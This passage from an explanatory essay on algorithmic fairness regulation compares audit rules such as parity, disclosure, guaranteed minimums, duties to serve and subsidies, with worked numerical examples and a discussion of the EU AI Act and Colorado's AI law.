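This argument can even support levelling down. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a retired man challenged a US pension rule that gave some women larger benefits than men in the same position. Under the statute, if he won, the women would lose the extra money and he would gain nothing. The Supreme Court still let him bring the case, because unequal treatment can stigmatise people as less worthy members of the community. It said a government can cure unequal treatment by either extending or withdrawing a benefit, but it upheld the pension rule.

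Derek Parfit raised the best-known objection in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* Blinding everyone who can see would make people more equal, but it would help nobody, so it is hard to say what would be good about it. A defender of parity can answer that a lender's refusal may be an insult, while blindness isn't. But levelling down can be insulting too. When courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools in the 1960s, the city closed them to Black and white residents alike. Few people could have taken this as a sign of respect. The Supreme Court allowed the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

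Parity on one measure can also damage a group's standing on another. If a one-price rule drives poor households out of a market, they are no longer marked out by a separate price, but they visibly lack something their neighbours have. In Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, employers may apply their low opinion of the group even to members who would have met any standard.

The dignity argument for a parity rule is strongest when a group visibly gets worse terms only because of its identity. The rule often helps the group financially too, because its members were paying more or a prejudiced firm was refusing them. The argument is weaker when the group gets a discount, since few students or pensioners feel demeaned by paying less. It is hardest to judge when a firm would respond to the rule by refusing both groups. The protected group then gets no material benefit, and any gain in standing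 depends partly on whether people see the refusal as fair or spiteful.

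## Which audit rules protect a group without inviting the harm?

Firms adapt to whatever an audit measures, so a regulator can compare audit rules by what each one leaves the deployer free to change.

| Rule | What the deployer can still change |
|---|---|
| Parity | The other group's terms, whom it serves, how accurate its model is |
| Full disclosure of the model and its data | Anything an unprejudiced firm might also choose |
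| Disclosure of a short summary of the model | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| A guaranteed minimum for the protected group | Whether to serve the group at all |
| A guaranteed minimum with a duty to serve | The quality of the service, and whether to stay in the market |
| A duty to search for a less discriminatory model | How hard it searches |
| A tax or subsidy | Anything, at a price |

### Full disclosure

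Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, begin with a public agency that builds its own model and has a limited number of places to fill. The agency wants good outcomes, but it may give extra weight to outcomes in the protected group. It maximises the sum, over every kind of applicant, of

ψ_g × θ(g,w) × t(g,w) × P(g,w),

where g is an applicant's group and w is everything else the agency knows about them. P is the share of applicants of that kind, θ is their expected outcome (their productivity, for example), t is the chance that the agency selects them, and ψ_g is the weight it gives their group.

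The best policy is to multiply each person's predicted productivity, θ, by their group's weight, ψ_g, and select everyone whose result is above a common cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 and the protected group has a weight of 1.25, its members need a predicted productivity of 8, while everyone else, with a weight of 1, needs 10. The weight changes who gets a place but not the prediction, so an agency that cares a great deal about equality should train its model the same way as one that doesn't care at all, using every available fact, including group membership. A less accurate model would only lead it to pick the wrong people within each group.

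This holds even if the training data are biased. Suppose managers rate women one point too low in performance reviews for the same work. The agency can still learn from the reviews which women work best, and then add the point back. To do that, it needs a good estimate of the bias, which the model assumes it has.

A regulator usually deals with private firms, some of them prejudiced. Suppose an employer has 50 jobs and 100 applicants, half of whom passed a skills test. Each applicant who passed would produce 10 units a day, and each of the others would produce 8. Both sets of applicants are split evenly between the south side of a river, where 80% of applicants belong to the protected group, and the north side, where 80% belong to the other group. An unprejudiced employer hires the 50 who passed, 25 from each group.

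A prejudiced employer values a protected worker's output at half its true worth. If the law bars the employer from using group membership, it can use addresses instead. It values northerners who failed the test at 7.2 on average and southerners who passed at 6, so it hires all 50 northerners, only 10 of whom belong to the protected group.

Banning addresses would stop this. But for another employer, an address might really predict performance, because staff who live far from the depot arrive late. A regulator who can't tell the two employers apart must either let the first discriminate or make the second hire worse staff. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. They prove that in their model some discrimination survives however the regulator resolves it, as long as prejudice changes how some firms rank applicants.

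Full disclosure removes the trade-off, because the regulator can use the training data to check whether addresses predict performance at each firm. It can then allow their use at the second employer and ban it at the first. The best rule keeps the ban on group membership and lets each firm use every other characteristic that predicts the outcome, but none that don't. Prejudiced and unprejudiced firms with the same data must then make the same decisions, and discrimination falls to zero. If firms disclose only their decision rule, the regulator gains nothing, because it can see that an employer prefers northerners but not why.

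This kind of audit is unlikely to backfire, since it doesn't require any particular result. For the same reason, it does nothing about gaps that an unprejudiced firm creates in pursuit of profit. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator wants exactly what an unprejudiced firm wants, including the same choice of outcome to predict. An auditor who accepted cost as that outcome would have approved the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health.

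They also assume that people with the same characteristics perform equally well whatever their group. In the earlier credit example, women repaid more reliably than men with the same experience, so keeping the ban on using group membership would still hurt women. Finally, the regulator must have full access and enough data to learn what truly predicts the outcome.

### When the auditor sees only a summary

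A modern credit model may have hundreds of inputs that interact in ways no auditor can follow. Some people therefore want to restrict lenders to models simple enough to understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares this restriction with letting the lender use a complex model while the regulator controls a short summary of it.

The summary is a regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The regulator sets the coefficients on those variables and the lender decides everything else, so the choice of variables matters a great deal. Suppose an employer's model gives 20 points for a degree and subtracts 10 for a career break. Men and women are equally likely to have degrees, but 40% of women and 20% of men have had a career break, so women score 2 points lower on average. An auditor who picks the variable that explains most of the variation in scores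 will choose degrees and miss this gap, which the auditor could close by choosing career breaks instead.

Blattner and colleagues call these an agnostic and a targeted explanation. They prove that a regulator who wants to narrow a gap between groups should examine the variables that best predict group membership. They also show that a complex model with a summary is better for the regulator than a simple model if the difference between what the lender and the regulator want is easier to summarise than the regulator's whole ideal model. A simple model's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only when the lender and the regulator disagree a lot, or in ways that a summary can't capture.

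They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables to predict repayment, and the simple model and the summaries used five each. A simulated lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Approval gap between non-minority and minority borrowers | Average squared prediction error |
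|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic explanation | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the approval gap, and the lender's model was still more accurate than the simple one. A regulator who insists on simple models may therefore end up with less accuracy and less equality.

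The simulation does not show that minority borrowers would be better off, since a gap can also close through levelling down or through loans that hurt the people who get them. The simulated lender also picks the most accurate model it is allowed to use, whereas a prejudiced lender could try to move its prejudice into the parts of the model that the summary misses.

### A guaranteed minimum instead of equality

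*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, recommends "levelling up" instead of parity. The regulator decides how much harm is acceptable and sets a minimum standard for every group. It might require a cancer-screening tool to detect at least 90% of cancers in each group. A hospital can't meet that standard by missing more cancers among the patients it already serves well. NIST's ceiling on false rejections works this way, but its limit on the difference between groups is a parity rule.

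A price ceiling for the protected group is also a guaranteed minimum, because it limits how bad the group's terms can be. Suppose the delivery company from the first example has to spend $800 on a depot to serve the poorer district. Its most profitable price there is still $40, but its profit from the district falls to $100.

| Ceiling in the poorer district | Subscribers there | Consumer surplus there | Profit there |
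|---|---|---|---|
| None (price is $40) | 30 | $450 | $100 |
| $35 | 35 | $613 | $75 |
| $30 | 40 | $800 | $0 |
| $25 | 0, because the company leaves | $0 | $0 |

The first $5 off the price costs the company $25 and gives the district's households $163. A small cut costs the company little because its profit hardly changes near the price that maximises it. But if the ceiling is below $30, the company would lose money in the district, so it closes the depot and the households lose all the benefit they got from it. A firm will withdraw if a guaranteed minimum costs it more than the profit it makes from the group, so a regulator needs to estimate that profit before choosing the minimum.

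### Duties to serve

A regulator can forbid the firm to withdraw. With a ceiling of $25 and a duty to serve both districts, the delivery company would lose $125 in the poorer district but still make $2,500 in the richer one, so it would stay. The poorer district's surplus would be about $1,013.

Governments already impose duties of this kind in some markets. Many utilities must connect any household in their area. US states run assigned-risk plans, which divide drivers whom no insurer wants among the state's insurers so that no single firm bears the whole cost. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 is weaker. It requires US regulators to assess whether banks help meet the credit needs of their communities, including poorer neighbourhoods, but doesn't oblige a bank to accept any particular borrower.

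A duty to serve needs to cover quality as well as price. Otherwise the delivery company could keep its depot open but send the poorer district's orders out last.

For loans, the combination can do damage. In the earlier lending example, the unregulated lender earned 10 from the protected group's 20 good applicants, rejected the group's 80 riskier ones, and earned 30 from the other group. Suppose the regulator requires it to approve at least 60% of the protected group.

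| Riskier applicants' chance of repaying | Group's benefit under equal approval rates | Under a 60% minimum, if the lender may withdraw | Under a 60% minimum with a duty to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.72 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.65 | 12 | 0 | −4 |

The minimum prevents levelling down, because the lender has no reason to turn away good borrowers in the other group. But when the riskier applicants' chance of repaying is 0.72 or 0.65, the 40 extra loans would cost the lender more than the 10 it earns from the group, so it stops lending to the group if it can. If it can't, it makes loans that hurt the borrowers. In the last row, the protected group would be better off if the lender levelled down.

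Guaranteed minimums are therefore safest when they apply to improvements people always want, such as lower prices or fewer false rejections. A minimum number of approvals helps a group only if the extra approvals benefit the people who receive them.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often use the same data to train several models that predict about equally well but approve different people. Under the disparate-impact doctrine described earlier, an employer that refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative may lose its defence. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models.

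A search might find alternatives like those in the credit simulation by Blattner and colleagues, where the two complex models with explanations differ by less than 1% in squared error, but one has an approval gap of 0.87 points and the other almost none. A lender using the simple model could switch to either one and both improve its accuracy and narrow its approval gap. A lender using the unrestricted model has a harder choice, because the targeted explanation raises its error by about 10%.

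This duty is less likely to backfire than a parity rule, because the deployer only has to adopt an alternative that serves its needs about as well. It loses little profit by complying, so it has little reason to drop a group or spend less on its model. But the duty achieves little where the existing model is already close to the most profitable one.

A deployer that must adopt any fairer alternative it finds also has a reason not to search hard. A regulator with the training data could run the search itself, or specify how many models a firm must try. The regulator should also check who gains approvals under each alternative, and reject any that narrows the gap between groups by turning away good borrowers.

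### Taxes and subsidies

A market may treat groups unequally even if no firm in it intends to. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2018 that advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software that spends a budget as cheaply as possible shows science and technology job ads to fewer of them. A regulator might respond by requiring each employer to reach men and women equally.

Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, show how such a rule can leave both sexes with fewer job ads. In a scaled-up version of their example, a website sells 1,000 ad views by men and 1,000 by women. Two employers and two retailers each have $1,000 to spend and keep whatever they don't spend. One employer values a view by a man at $1.50 and a view by a woman at $0.40, while one retailer values them at $5 and $2. The other employer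 and the other retailer each have these two values reversed.

Without a rule, every view costs $1.50. Each employer buys 333 views from the sex it prefers, so men and women see the same number of job ads overall, but each employer individually fails a parity test. If a rule makes each employer buy equal numbers of views by men and women, a pair of views is worth $1.90 to it. The retailers' budgets alone keep the price of a pair at $2, so both employers stop advertising and nobody sees a job ad. The retailers gain because they now pay $1 a view instead of $1.50.

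The regulator could instead set a minimum across all employers combined, such as 500 job-ad views by women. The website can meet it by giving employers a $0.50 subsidy for each view by a woman.

| | No rule | Parity for each employer | Minimum of 500 views by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ads seen by men | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| Job ads seen by women | 333 | 0 | 500 |
| Price of a view by a man | $1.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
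| Price of a view by a woman, before subsidy | $1.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The retailer that prefers women bears the cost, since its $1,000 now buys 500 views instead of 667. The website ends up with $250 more, even after paying the subsidy.

Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that taxes and subsidies can enforce a wide range of such rules. The website's operator doesn't need to know what a view is worth to each advertiser. It can start with a guess, then raise the subsidy when women see too few job ads and lower it when they see more than the minimum.

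The parity example may be unusual. Peysakhovich and colleagues also simulated 100 random markets for each rule, and parity never reduced the protected group's total exposure. But both groups' values in those markets came from the same distribution, so nearly every buyer spent its whole budget and almost none had a reason to leave. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about markets where some buyers are close to leaving.

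Subsidies can also hurt some of the people who receive them. In another of the paper's examples, a subsidy helps a protected group of buyers get more of a popular item. The buyers they displace then bid up the price of a second item, and one protected buyer ends up about 11% worse off. In the random markets, a minimum mostly moved benefits from other buyers to protected buyers, but a small share of protected buyers lost.

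### What the EU and Colorado require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose only if no other data would work, and under strict safeguards. Public bodies, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring and lending until December 2027 at the latest.

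The Act sets no parity measure, so it gives deployers no direct reason to level down. Its data duties encourage developers to collect better data on groups for which their models predict poorly, which helps those groups without making the model worse for others. The Act also gives supervisors access to training data and, in some cases, source code, so they could do something close to the full audit that Rambachan and colleagues describe.

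The main weakness is that the data duties fall on the developer, while the deployer usually decides the cut-offs and prices. If technical standards define "appropriate" steps as keeping the difference in error rates between groups below a limit, a developer could comply by making its model less accurate for the better-served group.

Colorado has moved away from regulating bias directly. Its 2024 AI law would have required users of AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced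 by Narrower Statute*).

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires deployers to tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or home. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the AI's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. Deployers don't have to test for bias or meet any parity measure, although the state's discrimination laws still apply.

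This law is very unlikely to cause levelling down, because it doesn't require any particular result for a group. But it also gives auditors little information. A refused applicant learns about their own case, not how the system treated similar people in another group, and deployers may withhold trade secrets. The law also doesn't cover advertising, so a deployer can still change whom it serves by choosing who hears about its product. A human review may help someone whose data were wrong, but a reviewer who can see an applicant's group may let their own mistaken beliefs affect the decision, like the loan officer in the earlier example.

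One provision of Colorado's law addresses the problem described earlier, where a rule on the deployer alone let the developer stop contributing. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination cases, and the law generally voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Both companies therefore have a reason to prevent discrimination.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the state as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber, a business lobby, wants that promise written into the rules.

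### A test to run before adopting a rule

A regulator can find most of the dangers in advance by answering five questions.

1. Who gets the better terms now? If it is the protected group, a rule that equalises those terms will probably hurt it, and a permitted gap will only soften the loss. The answer can depend on the measure, so the regulator should check prices, approval rates and approval rates among qualified people separately.
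2. Is the protected group barely profitable? If complying would cost the deployer more than it earns from the group, it will probably withdraw unless it has a duty to serve. For loans, the regulator should also ask whether the next people in line for approval would benefit from it.
3. Who controls the weights in the metric? If the score is an average over the deployer's own customers, the regulator should use a fixed reference population instead.
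4. Is accuracy a choice? If the deployer can save money by using a worse model, a minimum level of accuracy for each group is safer than equal accuracy.
5. What data would show a loss? The regulator should start recording each group's prices, sales, approvals and defaults before the rule begins, and count the people who leave or whom the deployer turns away.

Suppose the city council wants one delivery price everywhere and the company has the $800 depot. The poorer district already pays less, so the council should expect the rule to hurt that district. The district earns the company only $100 after the cost of the depot, and charging one price in both districts would reduce the company's profit by $200. The company would therefore close the depot and charge $60 in the richer district.

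The metric's weights aren't a problem, because the council compares two listed prices instead of an average. Accuracy also matters little, since the company already knows its demand curves. But the choice of data matters a lot. An auditor who checked only prices would find a single price of $60 and no gap. One who also counted subscribers would see the number in the poorer district fall from 30 to zero. If the council instead set a ceiling of $35 in the poorer district, the company would keep the depot open and five more households would subscribe.
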